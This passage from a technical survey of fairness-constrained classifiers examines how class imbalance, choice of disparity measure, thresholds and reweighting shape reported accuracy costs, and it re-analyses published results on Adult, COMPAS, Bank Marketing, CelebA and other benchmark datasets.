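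The loss in accuracy alone doesn't show how severe the problem is. The next table compares the linear version of SearchFair with the unconstrained model on four datasets. In Communities and Crime, each record is an American community, the label is whether its violent crime rate is above average, and the groups are based on the white share of its population.

| Dataset | Unconstrained accuracy | Accuracy near parity | Constant classifier | Accuracy lost | Share of the advantage over the constant classifier lost |
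|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 81% | 76% | 76% | 5 points | All |
| Dutch census | 81% | 77% | 52% | 4 points | 14% |
| COMPAS | 66% | 55% | 54% | 11 points | 92% |
| Communities and Crime | 84% | 67% | 66% | 17 points | 94% |

The losses on Adult and the Dutch census look alike, but the Dutch classifier is still useful and the Adult one is not.

Two choices by Lohaus and colleagues probably made the collapse on Adult more likely. They used only nine features, leaving out capital gains and losses, which help to identify people with high incomes, and they used the hinge loss. For anyone whose chance of a positive label is below one half, the expected hinge loss is lowest at a score of −1, whether that chance is 2% or 45%. When nearly everyone is below one half, the scores bunch together and the ranking is lost. The log loss keeps the ranking because it is lowest when the predicted probability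 equals the true one. A logistic regression that rejects everyone at a cut-off of one half may therefore still be useful at a lower cut-off, although selection rates may then differ between groups again.

### Ratio and gap when few people are selected

Suppose group A has 800 people with a base rate of 12%, and group B has 200 people with a base rate of 6%. Then 96 + 12 = 108 of the 1,000 people have positive labels, so rejecting everyone is 89.2% accurate. Now suppose a model selects 8% of group A (64 people) and 3% of group B (6 people). The selection rates differ by only 5 percentage points, but the disparate impact ratio is 3/8 = 0.375, less than half of the 0.8 that the 80% rule requires.

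Whether the model passes depends on the measure. In one supplementary test, Lohaus and colleagues shortlisted all settings with a gap below 5 points. This model would qualify if it rejected one more person from group A, even though its ratio would be 0.38. With a limit of 10 points, the model could pass without selecting anyone from group B. If all 70 selected people came from group A, the gap would be 70/800, or 8.75 points.

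KDD Census-Income, one of the survey's datasets, is a real example. It resembles Adult and has the same $50,000 cut-off, but only 6% of its 284,556 people are above it, partly because it includes children. The logistic regression's selection rates for men and women differ by 2 percentage points, one of the smallest gaps in the survey. But the other published figures imply that the model selected about 2.8% of the men and 0.8% of the women, so the women's rate was about 0.3 times the men's.

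The ratio is also imprecise at these rates. With only six people selected from group B, the 95% interval around 0.375 runs from 0.16 to 0.85. For a classifier that rejects everyone, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the software needs a convention for what to report. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, prefer differences partly because division by zero is less of a problem. They also argue that differences are easier to interpret, which is doubtful here because a 5-point gap means something quite different at a selection rate of 8% than at 60%.

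When positive labels are common, the ratio becomes the more lenient measure. If a classifier passes 95% of one group and 85% of another, the ratio is 0.89, even though members of the second group fail three times as often.

### Closing the gap by selecting fewer people

The employer in the example can satisfy the 80% rule by selecting 13 people from group B instead of 6, or 30 people from group A instead of 64. To estimate how each change affects accuracy, suppose that the model's probabilities are correct and that scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.7, which roughly reproduces the base rates. About 51 of the original 70 selections are then right, and accuracy is 92.4%. Selecting seven more people from B adds about two expected errors, and rejecting 34 more from A adds about seven.

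Both cases would pass, with accuracies of 92.2% and 91.7%. Few test sets are large enough to detect this difference, but the employer would select 77 people in the first case and 36 in the second.

As with the perfect classifier earlier, changing decisions in the smaller group loses less accuracy. Here that means selecting more people, or fewer when the smaller group is the favoured one. This probably explains most of a contrast that Zafar and colleagues report. On Adult, their constrained classifiers rejected some men and selected more women, whereas on Bank Marketing, as noted earlier, they only rejected favoured clients. Zafar and colleagues report that this lost less accuracy but don't explain why.

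Group size may be the reason. In Adult, the favoured group, men, is the larger one, with 30,527 people against 14,695 women. Closing the gap by one percentage point means selecting 147 more women or 305 fewer men. In Bank Marketing, the favoured group is clients under 25 or over 60. They subscribe more often than other clients (34% against 10%), but there are only 1,978 of them against 39,210 others. Closing the gap by one point means selecting 20 fewer clients from the small group or 392 more from the large one.

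The covariance constraint shifts labels with the same asymmetry. With a multiplier of λ on Bank Marketing, the label of a young or old client falls by 0.952λ and everyone else's rises by 0.048λ. On Adult, a man's label falls by 0.325λ and a woman's rises by 0.675λ.

### Reweighting, resampling and thresholds

A logistic regression's average prediction matches the share of positive labels, which is 10.8% here, so most predicted probabilities are far below one half and the model selects few people. Engineers often correct for this without using group membership, but the corrections still change both disparity measures.

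**Class weights** multiply the loss of each positively labelled person by a number k. If the model fits well, this multiplies everyone's predicted odds by k, which adds ln k to every score. The usual k gives both labels the same total weight. In the example, k = 892/108 = 8.26, so every score rises by 2.11. If the cut-off stays at one half, the model then selects everyone whose true probability exceeds 10.8%, the overall base rate.

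**Resampling** repeats positive examples or discards negative ones until the labels balance. On average it has the same effect as weighting, but it adds some noise. Discarding negatives would leave 216 of the 1,000 people for training. Repeating positives keeps everyone, but the training data still contains only 12 distinct successful members of group B.

**Moving the threshold** gets the same selections without retraining. The table applies three cut-offs to the example, under the same assumptions as before.

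| Rule | A selected | B selected | Ratio | Gap | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0 points | 89% | 50% |
| Cut-off of 0.7 | 4.3% | 1.4% | 0.33 | 2.9 points | 92% | 64% |
| Cut-off of 0.5 | 8% | 3% | 0.38 | 5 points | 92% | 73% |
| Class weights (cut-off of 0.108) | 27% | 14% | 0.51 | 13 points | 84% | 85% |

The ranking of applicants is the same in the last three rows, and none of them has a fairness constraint. Yet a stricter cut-off nearly halves the gap, and class weights raise the ratio by a third while more than doubling the gap. Class weights also make the model less accurate than one that rejects everyone.

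Class weights distort the results when a paper compares an unweighted ordinary model with a constrained one that also balances the classes. If the ratio rises from 0.38 to 0.60, the weights alone account for more than half of the improvement. If the paper used the gap in selection rates instead, it might conclude that the constraint did harm. Researchers can avoid this by training four models, with and without class weights and with and without the constraint, or by comparing all methods at the same total number of selections.

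Some weights do depend on the group. The reductions method described earlier uses them to impose its constraint, so reweighting can be either the fairness method itself or a separate choice that obscures the method's effect. Preferential sampling, which Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2010, duplicates some records near the decision boundary and drops others until positive labels are equally common in both groups. Zafar and colleagues found that it performed worst of the methods they compared and never reached a ratio of 0.8 on either dataset.

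### Fairness measures when positive labels are rare

Brzezinski and colleagues studied how imbalance affects six fairness measures, whatever the classifier. They listed all 553,270,671 ways to divide a hypothetical test set of 56 people by group, true label and prediction, then examined how each measure's values were distributed at each level of imbalance. The selection-rate gap was one of the two most stable measures. The equal opportunity gap is measured only among people with positive labels, so when those people were rare, it could take only a few values and was much more likely to be exactly zero.

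They checked this on Adult by drawing subsets of 1,100 people, half of them women, with between 1% and 99% positive labels. They trained six kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, on 50 random splits of each subset. Again the selection-rate gap was stable, but the equal opportunity gap became unreliable when positive labels were rare. At 1%, a test set of 363 people contains about four with a positive label, two women and two men, so the equal opportunity gap can only be 0, 50 or 100 points.

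The stability of the selection-rate gap offers limited reassurance. The list of possible cases weights a model that selects half of everyone the same as one that selects almost nobody, but a classifier trained on rare positive labels usually selects few people, so its gap is small whatever its selection-rate ratio. The Adult subsets were also built with equal base rates for men and women, which removes the main source of disparity in the full dataset. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that equal opportunity needs many positive labels in every group.

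*FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses a related problem by adjusting training for the smallest combinations of group and label, such as high-income women in Adult, who make up 1,179 of the 32,561 training examples. The method lowers the score of each person's correct label by a margin, so the model must score that label higher to get the same loss. The margin is larger for rarer classes and groups. The trained classifier doesn't need the sensitive attribute to make predictions.

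The effect was largest for neural networks. On CelebA the task was to detect blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. With the reductions method set to a tolerance of 0.01, the violation of equality of odds rose from 6.7% in training to 20.3% in testing. With the margins, it fell from 5.3% in training to 2.8% in testing.

Deng and colleagues also ran logistic regressions on Adult with the same reductions method. They score each model by the average of its balanced error (100% minus balanced accuracy) and its fairness violation. A constant classifier scores 25%, much worse than the 13% to 16% in these tests, so a model doesn't improve its score by collapsing to a constant prediction. The balanced errors below follow from the published scores.

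| Tolerance | Violation, ordinary loss | Violation, FIFA | Balanced error, ordinary loss | Balanced error, FIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 2.8% | 21.9% | 24.2% |
| 0.05 | 7.9% | 4.9% | 21.9% | 22.2% |
| 0.10 | 10.1% | 6.0% | 21.8% | 21.8% |

At the loosest tolerance, the margins reduced the violation by four points without raising the balanced error. At the tightest, they reduced it by about the same amount but raised the balanced error by more than two points. With a constraint on selection rates instead, the violation on test data fell from 3.7% to 0.01%. The balanced error was about 28%, well below the 50% of a classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone.

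These gains are probably somewhat overstated. For each method, Deng and colleagues report the setting that scored best on the test set. Their own method has several more hyperparameters to tune, so it had more chances to score well by luck. On the Dutch census data, the scores differed by less than a tenth of a point.

### The income cut-off in Adult

Class imbalance in the Adult dataset is partly a result of its $50,000 income cut-off. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) points out that the median income in the United States in 1994 was $26,000. The cut-off was at the 76th percentile for everyone, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A classifier that predicts an income below $50,000 for everyone is therefore right about 89% of women but only 69% of men. It selects men and women at the same rate, but its accuracy is 20 points higher for women, the group with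 lower incomes. Ding and colleagues call it untypical for models to do better on a historically disadvantaged group.

Rebuilding the dataset from census surveys with exact incomes made it possible to move the income cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000. Accuracy and measured disparity changed substantially with the cut-off. Equalizing selection rates reduced accuracy significantly more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000.

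This happens for two reasons. Base rates can differ a lot only at intermediate cut-offs, because almost everyone has a positive label at a very low cut-off and almost nobody does at a very high one. The maximum accuracy loss also depends on the cut-off. Near the median, a constant classifier is right only about half the time, so a model has far more accuracy to lose than at $50,000, where rejecting everyone is right three quarters of the time. The standard $50,000 cut-off therefore favours the conclusion that fairness constraints reduce accuracy only slightly.

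*FETA* (2022) uses the rebuilt data with a cut-off of $30,000 because Ding and colleagues had found the most severe unfairness near that level. This is reasonable as a harder test, but the larger disparity also leaves a method the most room to improve. The results aren't comparable with those at $50,000, even though both datasets are called Adult.

### What to report beside accuracy

The constant classifier's accuracy belongs in the same table as the methods, calculated on the same test splits. It takes no training, and without it a reader can't tell that a model with 76% accuracy on Adult does about as well as one that gives everyone the same prediction.

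Balanced accuracy shows the same collapse in a single number, but in the example it gives one missed positive label as much weight as eight wrongly selected people. It is highest when the cut-off equals the base rate, which means selecting about 240 people when only 108 have positive labels. An employer with 70 places should compare methods at 70 selections, regardless of their balanced accuracy at other cut-offs.

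A comparison should report each group's selection rate separately, with the counts behind it. A reader can work out the ratio, the gap and the uncertainty in both from 64 of 800 in group A and 6 of 200 in group B. The same counts for the constrained model show whether it met the constraint by selecting seven more people from group B or by turning away 34 more from group A.

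## What published comparisons found, dataset by dataset

Published accuracy costs depend on the model a study starts from, the features it uses and the disparity it leaves in place. Three questions help in judging whether a comparison between methods is fair:

1. Do the methods end up with the same disparity?
2. Did each method get the same amount of tuning, on data kept apart from the test set?
3. Does the comparison include a simple baseline, an ordinary model with a separate threshold for each group?

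Accuracies should be compared at similar levels of disparity, as results on Adult show. Zafar and colleagues gave their covariance-constrained logistic regression access to sex and measured an accuracy of 83.9%, with a selection-rate gap of 9 points. An ordinary logistic regression with group thresholds reached only 82.8%, but its gap was 1 point. When Zafar and colleagues loosened the thresholds to allow about the same gap as the constrained model, accuracy rose to 84.0% with a gap of 7 points, so the constrained model's 1.1-point lead had come entirely from its larger disparity.

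Tuning can change a ranking just as easily. Lohaus and colleagues chose the regularization strength and kernel width that gave the highest cross-validated accuracy, without considering fairness. Under that rule, the covariance constraint often failed to produce fair classifiers with flexible models. In a supplementary test, they instead chose the fairest setting among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy. On most datasets, the methods that had failed now produced classifiers as fair as those of SearchFair and of Cotter and colleagues' method. Lohaus and colleagues prefer the first rule because the second makes it impossible to tell whether the constraint or the tuning produced the fairness, though that distinction doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants a good classifier.

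Group thresholds belong in the comparison because they are the most accurate way to equalise selection rates when the model's probabilities are correct, and they take seconds to compute. A method that uses group membership in its decisions should at least match their accuracy, which is an upper limit for methods that don't.

### Eleven thousand models on census data

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, designed a large experiment to address these problems. They limited differences in error rates, not selection rates. They measured violations of equalized odds as the largest difference between any two groups in either the share of truly positive people selected or the share of truly negative people selected.

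They compared 20 algorithms. Four were ordinary models: gradient-boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 combined these models with five fairness methods:

- the randomized version of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method
- the grid-search version of the same method
- FairGBM, which builds fairness limits into gradient boosting
- learned fair representations, which re-encode the features before training
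- the correlation remover, which subtracts from each feature the part that group membership linearly predicts

Each algorithm ran with 50 randomly drawn settings, giving 1,000 models per experiment. Five of the datasets came from Folktables, a package of census survey data that Ding and colleagues assembled to replace Adult. They range from 0.6 million to 2.3 million people, and the tasks are to predict income, employment, commuting time, health insurance coverage and whether someone has moved house. Cruz and Hardt ran each of these tasks once with four racial groups and once with two. A medical survey of 49,075 people brought the total to 11 experiments and 11,000 models.

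A constrained model and an ordinary one are hard to compare directly because the constrained one is usually fairer but less accurate. Cruz and Hardt address this with unprocessing, which takes any trained model and chooses the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy, with no fairness limit. Suppose an ordinary model, A, has 84% accuracy and a 12-point violation, while model B comes from a fairness method and has 81% accuracy and a 3-point violation. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy to only 82.5%, A has the better scores. A should then be more accurate than B when A's group thresholds are set to allow a 3-point violation.

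To test this prediction, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and kept the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They then computed the best group thresholds for that model at every permitted violation, in steps of one point, and measured the results on test data. In all 11 experiments, the model with these thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of violation, within 95% confidence intervals.

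If anything, the comparison favored the competing models. Cruz and Hardt plotted all 1,000 models on the test data, so the best of them benefited from luck, while the threshold model had been chosen beforehand.

On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method: the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and the grid search for moving house. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may do better partly because they use more computation. The randomized reductions method, for example, took about ten times as long to fit as the boosted trees alone. Group thresholds could also be applied to the better scores that the correlation remover and grid search produced on these tasks.

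Some experiments showed little about how the methods differ. When the data included only Black and white people, the most accurate models for predicting employment and moving house had violations below one point before any correction. Cruz and Hardt advise against using these two-group versions as fairness benchmarks. On the medical survey, the confidence intervals were wide enough to hide moderate differences between methods.

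### What carries over to selection rates

Group thresholds probably did so well because the best model's probabilities were close to correct, and in that case thresholds also work well for selection rates. They are simpler to set for selection rates, because a single threshold per group can set that group's rate. Equality of odds requires two rates to match across groups, which a single threshold per group usually can't achieve exactly, so the method may have to make some decisions at random.

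The accuracy lost by enforcing equality of odds is a poor guide to the accuracy lost by limiting disparate impact. A classifier can satisfy equality of odds perfectly and still select men twice as often as women, as in the earlier hiring example.

The experiment also settles little about logistic regression. On the income and health insurance tasks, no model based on logistic regression reached the region of high accuracy and low violation that Cruz and Hardt plotted in detail. The most accurate model was always a form of boosted trees. Logistic regression's probabilities may be further from the true ones than those of boosted trees, which would give constrained training more room to beat thresholds.

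A US employer also can't assume that it may lawfully set a separate threshold for each sex. Comparing a group-blind classifier with the threshold curve shows how much accuracy it loses by not using the group. Unprocessing can help explain the loss. If a covariance constraint has only raised women's scores relative to men's, group thresholds can undo the change and recover the original accuracy. If it has changed how women rank against each other, for example by rewarding long hair as in Lipton and colleagues' simulation, no threshold can restore the original ranking.

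### Adult

Zafar and colleagues tested logistic regression on Adult, averaging results over five random 70/30 splits of 45,222 people. Their unconstrained model was 84.6% accurate and selected 26% of the men and 8% of the women, a gap of 18 points and a disparate impact ratio of about 0.31. A support vector machine gave nearly the same results, with 84.7% accuracy.

Group thresholds lowered accuracy by 0.6 points when they reduced the gap to 7 points, and by 1.8 points when they reduced it to 1. Accuracy fell by about 0.05 points per point of reduction over the first 11 points, and by about 0.2 over the next six. This matches Zeng and colleagues' theorem, which predicts that each further point of reduction lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

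The covariance-constrained model with access to sex lost 0.7 points of accuracy and left a 9-point gap between the selection rates of men and women. A gap that large would satisfy the 80% rule only if the model selected at least 45% of the men, and the unconstrained model selected 26%. So the 0.7-point loss doesn't show how much accuracy the model would lose by complying with the 80% rule.

At similar gaps, the constrained model and separate thresholds for men and women differed in accuracy by only 0.1 points. Each test set had about 13,600 people, so even if the two classifiers disagreed about only 2% of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.12 points on one split. A near tie is also expected, because a constrained logistic regression that uses sex as a feature reduces the covariance mainly by changing the weight on sex, which amounts to setting a different threshold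 for each group.

When the covariance-constrained model could not use sex, the thresholds had the best balance of accuracy and disparity. The constrained model did slightly better on Adult and slightly worse on Bank Marketing than an earlier method by Kamishima and colleagues, which penalizes statistical dependence between decisions and the sensitive attribute. These small differences should not decide the choice between the two methods, but only the constrained model can make decisions without the sensitive attribute.

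Lohaus and colleagues found a 5-point loss in accuracy on the same dataset because, as described earlier, their linear methods closed the gap by becoming constant classifiers. They trained on only 10,000 people, with fewer features and a different loss function than Zafar and colleagues, and their starting model was 3.6 points less accurate.

With the more flexible kernel, SearchFair reached a gap of 1 point and Cotter and colleagues' method a gap of 2 points, both at an error of 24%. The covariance constraint had an error of 18% but left a 20-point gap. The comparison has no group-threshold baseline, but randomly choosing between a classifier and a rule that rejects everyone can match the disparities. If the employer uses the covariance-constrained model for a random twentieth of the applicants and rejects everyone else, the expected gap is 1 point and the expected error is 23.7%, about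 the same as SearchFair. On this version of Adult, neither SearchFair nor Cotter and colleagues' method did measurably better than rejecting almost everyone.

Khatti and colleagues trained a neural network on 26,048 people from the Adult dataset, with the target ratio written directly into the constraint. The network was 81.4% accurate at a ratio of 0.8 and 80.8% accurate at 0.9. Both accuracies are for the training data from a single split, but the test results were similar.

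Khatti and colleagues show the unconstrained network's accuracy only in a plot, but they also trained the network under a different fairness limit, which they call equal impact, and it was 84.6% accurate. An unconstrained network should do about as well or better, so the 80% rule lowered accuracy by roughly 3.3 points or more. On Adult, that is more than a third of the network's advantage over a constant classifier, which makes it hard to accept their conclusion that constraints can be satisfied without compromising accuracy.

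Imposing both limits at once lowered accuracy to 75.7%, compared with 75.6% for rejecting everyone. The difference is 32 people out of 26,048.

In three studies of the Adult dataset, closing all or most of the gap reduced accuracy by 1.8, 3.3 and 5 points. The studies differ in features, loss function, model and use of the sex attribute, and these differences changed the drop in accuracy far more than the choice between two well-tuned methods did in Zafar and colleagues' experiment.

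### Bank Marketing

Accuracy fell much less on the Bank Marketing dataset. In Zafar and colleagues' experiment, the unconstrained logistic regression was 91.1% accurate and selected 25% of clients outside the 25-to-60 age range but only 6% of those within it. With the age group as a feature, the covariance constraint reduced the 19-point gap to 1 point and accuracy to 90.8%, a loss of 0.3 points. Group thresholds removed the gap and reduced accuracy to 90.9%, a loss of 0.2 points.

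The accuracy loss is small mainly because the favoured group is small, with 1,978 of the 41,188 clients in Zafar and colleagues' count. Closing a 19-point gap by rejecting members of that group changes about 376 decisions, or 0.9% of the total. Accuracy could fall by at most 0.9 points, even if every changed decision became an error.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit for any dataset:

accuracy cost of group thresholds ≤ smaller group's share × points of gap closed

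The limit holds because one can always close the gap by changing decisions only in the smaller group, and each changed decision adds at most one error. The actual loss in accuracy is usually much smaller, since the thresholds change the least certain decisions first.

Rejecting every client would be 88.7% accurate, so the unconstrained model's advantage was only 2.4 points. The covariance constraint reduced accuracy by 0.3 points, about an eighth of that advantage. If the constrained and unconstrained models disagree on 0.9% of a 12,400-person test set, the standard error of this loss is a little under 0.1 points. The loss is therefore probably real, but the 0.1-point difference between the constraint and the thresholds could easily be chance.

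### Law School

Khatti and colleagues trained what was in effect a logistic regression on the Law School data. With a target ratio of 0.8, it was 90.1% accurate on 16,638 training examples. Predicting that everyone passes the bar exam is 89.1% accurate, because 89.1% of the labels are positive.

The 80% rule had essentially no effect on accuracy here because the published constraint values imply that the model's ratio was already about 0.81, so the limit wasn't binding. A target of 0.9 was binding and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points to 89.9%, or about 36 more people misclassified.

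The columns reporting each group's accuracy are labeled male and female, but the counts match the two racial groups in the data. At a ratio of 0.8, the linear model classified 164 more people correctly than a constant classifier would, and 148 of them were in the smaller racial group. To raise the ratio, the model had to predict a pass for more members of that group, and 34 of the 36 additional errors occurred there.

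The Law School dataset can show whether a solver reaches its target ratio, but it is a poor test of accuracy because even a constraint that made the model useless could lower accuracy by only one point.

### COMPAS

Among the common benchmarks, accuracy falls most on COMPAS relative to the size of the selection-rate gap. In each of ten runs, Lohaus and colleagues trained on 5,000 defendants and tested on the other 2,214. Their unconstrained linear model had an error of 34% and a selection-rate gap of 20 percentage points between white and non-white defendants.

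| Linear method | Selection-rate gap | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20 points | 34% |
| Covariance constraint | 3 points | 42% |
| SearchFair | 3 points | 45% |
| Cotter and colleagues | 6 points | 46% |
| Constant classifier | 0 points | 46% |

The covariance constraint and SearchFair ended with the same gap, which makes this a rare matched comparison. The covariance constraint, the simpler method, had an error 3 points lower, but the difference is not quite convincing. The errors varied across repetitions with standard deviations of 1 and 2 points. The difference is about 1.8 standard errors after the correction for overlapping splits described earlier, if the two methods' errors are treated as independent.

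All of these accuracy losses look too high. About a third of the defendants in COMPAS are white, so by the limit above, group thresholds could close 17 points of the gap while losing at most about 5.8 points of accuracy. The covariance constraint lost 8 points and SearchFair lost 11. On these rounded figures, at least 2 of the 8 points and 5 of the 11 therefore came from how these models met the parity constraint, which was without using race and with a linear boundary fitted by the hinge loss. Lohaus and colleagues didn't include group thresholds, so a reader of their results alone could easily conclude that parity on COMPAS is nearly incompatible with prediction.

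The flexible kernel reduced the accuracy losses somewhat. Cotter and colleagues' method reached a gap of 4 points with an error of 40%, compared with 32% for the unconstrained kernel model. SearchFair had the same 40% error with a gap of 7 points. The covariance constraint can't be ranked against these two because it had a lower error, 35%, but a larger gap, 12 points.

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, use COMPAS to study a harder problem, where the sensitive attribute is not recorded. They use the other features to estimate each person's probability of belonging to each hidden group. They then remove from every feature the part that those probabilities predict, and fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the remaining dependence. They report large reductions in disparity with a modest loss of accuracy on Adult, COMPAS and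 a heart arrhythmia dataset.

These results address a different question from the studies above, because Lin and Booth first have to decide which features reveal the hidden groups. For classification on real data, they compare the candidates by the disparity between the estimated groups, so a candidate can be chosen because its disparity is small. A small gap between the estimated groups is then partly a product of the selection, and it is weak evidence about the gap between Black and white defendants unless the estimated groups correspond closely to race.

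Their theory is more helpful for understanding why costs differ between datasets. In the simplest case, a linear regression predicts a numerical outcome from one feature whose average differs between two groups. Removing the difference in averages leaves

share of the explained variance that survives = σ² / [σ² + p(1 − p)μ²]

where σ² is the feature's variance within each group, μ is the difference between the group averages and p is one group's share of the population. If the groups are equally large and their averages are two standard deviations apart, p(1 − p)μ² equals σ² and half of the explained variance disappears. With a difference of half a standard deviation, the loss is only about 6%. The formula says nothing directly about classification accuracy, but a logistic regression whose best features separate the groups strongly will face the same difficulty.

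### German Credit

On German Credit, the unconstrained linear model that Lohaus and colleagues trained had an average gap of 5 points, which may be only sampling noise. As calculated earlier, a classifier that selects men and women at exactly the same 70% rate would have an average absolute gap of 4.6 points on a test set this small.

The four linear fairness methods produced gaps of 3 to 7 points and errors of 25% to 27%. The unconstrained model's error was 25%, and the standard deviations were 2 to 3 points. The covariance constraint produced a larger measured gap than the unconstrained model. Lohaus and colleagues attribute this to slight overfitting on the small dataset and conclude that all the methods perform comparably. Even that conclusion is too strong, because the size of the test set and the faulty sex variable kept the experiment from detecting a difference as large as the one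 on Adult.

### Larger datasets

Larger datasets make it easier to separate the methods, and the rankings from COMPAS don't always hold on them. On the Dutch census data, with 50,420 people in each test set, the linear methods were nearly tied. Without a constraint, the gap was 17 points and the error was 19%. The covariance constraint reduced the gap to 3 points and SearchFair reduced it to 2, both with an error of 23%. Cotter and colleagues' method left a gap of 4 points with an error of 25%, and its error varied more between repetitions.

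The methods differ clearly on CelebA, where Lohaus and colleagues used 38 descriptive labels to predict whether a celebrity is smiling. Each test set had more than 192,000 images.

| Linear method | Difference in mean scores | Selection-rate gap | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.51 | 25 points | 16% |
| Covariance constraint | 0.02 | 21 points | 16% |
| SearchFair | 0.42 | 2 points | 19% |

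The covariance constraint nearly eliminated the difference in mean scores but barely changed the selection-rate gap. SearchFair closed the gap because it measures the decisions themselves, though it left most of the difference in mean scores in place. With the flexible kernel, SearchFair reduced the gap from 20 points to 1 and lowered accuracy by only 2 points, while the covariance constraint still left a gap of 17 points. These differences are many times larger than the variation between repetitions.

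CelebA also has almost equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling faces, so a constant classifier has an error of 48%. A method that reached parity by rejecting everyone would lose a lot of accuracy, which makes SearchFair's success more meaningful there than on Adult.

The Folktables results from Cruz and Hardt partly agree with the older benchmarks. Group thresholds performed best on Adult and Bank Marketing in Zafar and colleagues' plots, and they matched or beat every other method in Cruz and Hardt's experiment, on census datasets up to fifty times as large. Methods that only alter the training data did poorly in both comparisons. Preferential sampling was the weakest method in Zafar and colleagues' comparison, and the two methods of this type in Cruz and Hardt's experiment did worse than the randomized reductions method and FairGBM. The agreement is encouraging, but the two comparisons used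 different fairness criteria.

In Kliachkin and colleagues' test on newer census data from Oklahoma, the constraint narrowed the selection-rate gap by 8 points and lowered accuracy by 3.5. On the older Adult dataset, group thresholds narrowed the gap by 11 points and lowered accuracy by 0.6. The Oklahoma result probably overstates the accuracy lost to parity, because the test constrained average losses rather than selection rates.

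### The results side by side

The table lists the results for which both a disparity and an accuracy are reported or can be calculated. Accuracy losses are in percentage points relative to the unconstrained model in the same study. Zafar and colleagues' unconstrained model did not use the sensitive attribute. Lohaus and colleagues round errors to whole percentages, so their accuracy losses may be off by up to a point. The rows for Khatti and colleagues show results on training data.

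| Dataset and size | Study | Model | Target | Disparity before and after | Accuracy cost | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 45,222 | Zafar and colleagues | Logistic regression, group thresholds | Equal rates | Gap 18 → 1 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Adult, 45,222 | Zafar and colleagues | Logistic regression, group thresholds | Gap of about 9 | Gap 18 → 7 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Adult, 45,222 | Zafar and colleagues | Logistic regression with sex, covariance limit | Low covariance | Gap 18 → 9 | 0.7 | 5 |
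| Adult, 48,842 | Lohaus and colleagues | Linear, covariance limit | Zero covariance | Gap 25 → 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Adult, 32,561 | Khatti and colleagues | Neural network | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio about 0.35 → 0.8 | 3.3 or more | 1 |
| Bank Marketing, 41,188 | Zafar and colleagues | Logistic regression with age group, covariance limit | Low covariance | Gap 19 → 1 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Bank Marketing, 41,188 | Zafar and colleagues | Logistic regression, group thresholds | Equal rates | Gap 19 → 0 | 0.2 | 5 |
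| Law School, 20,798 | Khatti and colleagues | Linear with sigmoid output | Ratio 0.9 | Ratio 0.81 → 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| COMPAS, 7,214 | Lohaus and colleagues | Linear, covariance limit | Zero covariance | Gap 20 → 3 | 8 | 10 |
| German Credit, 1,000 | Lohaus and colleagues | Linear, covariance limit | Zero covariance | Gap 5 → 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Dutch census, 60,420 | Lohaus and colleagues | Linear, covariance limit | Zero covariance | Gap 17 → 3 | 4 | 10 |
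| CelebA, 202,599 | Lohaus and colleagues | Flexible kernel, SearchFair | Equal rates | Gap 20 → 1 | 2 | 10 |

In the table, the accuracy loss depends more on the dataset than on how much of the gap a method closed. Closing 18 or 19 points of the gap lowered accuracy by 0.2 or 0.3 points on Bank Marketing, while closing 17 points lowered it by 8 points on COMPAS.

Zafar and colleagues simulated two datasets of 4,000 people with the same features and labels, and made the sensitive attribute more closely related to the label in the second. Logistic regression was 87% accurate on both, but its gap was 41 points on the first and 66 on the second.

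| | Accuracy at the original gap | Accuracy at a partly closed gap | Accuracy at a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker relationship | 87% (gap 41) | 82% (gap 18) | 74% |
| Stronger relationship | 87% (gap 66) | 71% (gap 24) | 60% |

The constraint lowered accuracy twice as much on the second dataset as on the first, a difference that could not be predicted from the unconstrained accuracy. On both datasets, closing the last part of the gap lowered accuracy more per point than closing the first part.

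### Multipliers against projection

Multipliers and projection lead to the same classifier for an unpenalized logistic regression with a covariance limit, so comparing their accuracy would only test whether both programs had reached the optimum. Most published comparisons also change something besides the method.

Cruz and Hardt's experiment compared a correlation remover, which is a least-squares projection of the data, with two reductions methods, which adjust multipliers. With boosted trees, the randomized reductions method gave a clearly better balance of accuracy and error-rate parity than the correlation remover. The correlation remover equalises the groups' average features, but this doesn't imply equal error rates, and boosted trees can use any remaining differences between the groups. The result is a good reason not to combine data projection with boosted trees when the goal is equalised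 odds, but it has little bearing on logistic regression and selection rates.

The comparisons described alongside the projection methods have similar limitations. Alghamdi and colleagues used boosted trees under an error-rate limit. Buyl and colleagues compared two penalties on neural networks, neither of which adjusts a multiplier to meet a limit.

Lohaus and colleagues unintentionally measured noise by testing the same optimization problem twice. They treated the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues and the linear constraint of Donini and colleagues as separate methods, both with a tolerance of zero. The two formulas differ only by a constant factor, which makes no difference when the limit is zero. Yet on Communities and Crime, with a linear model, one version left a gap of 15 points and the other 12. Across all six datasets and both kernels, the two versions' errors differed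 by up to one percentage point.

Those differences must come from tuning, solver tolerance and random choices in the setup. In an experiment of this kind, a claimed advantage of one point in error or three points in the gap is no larger than the difference between two results for the same method.

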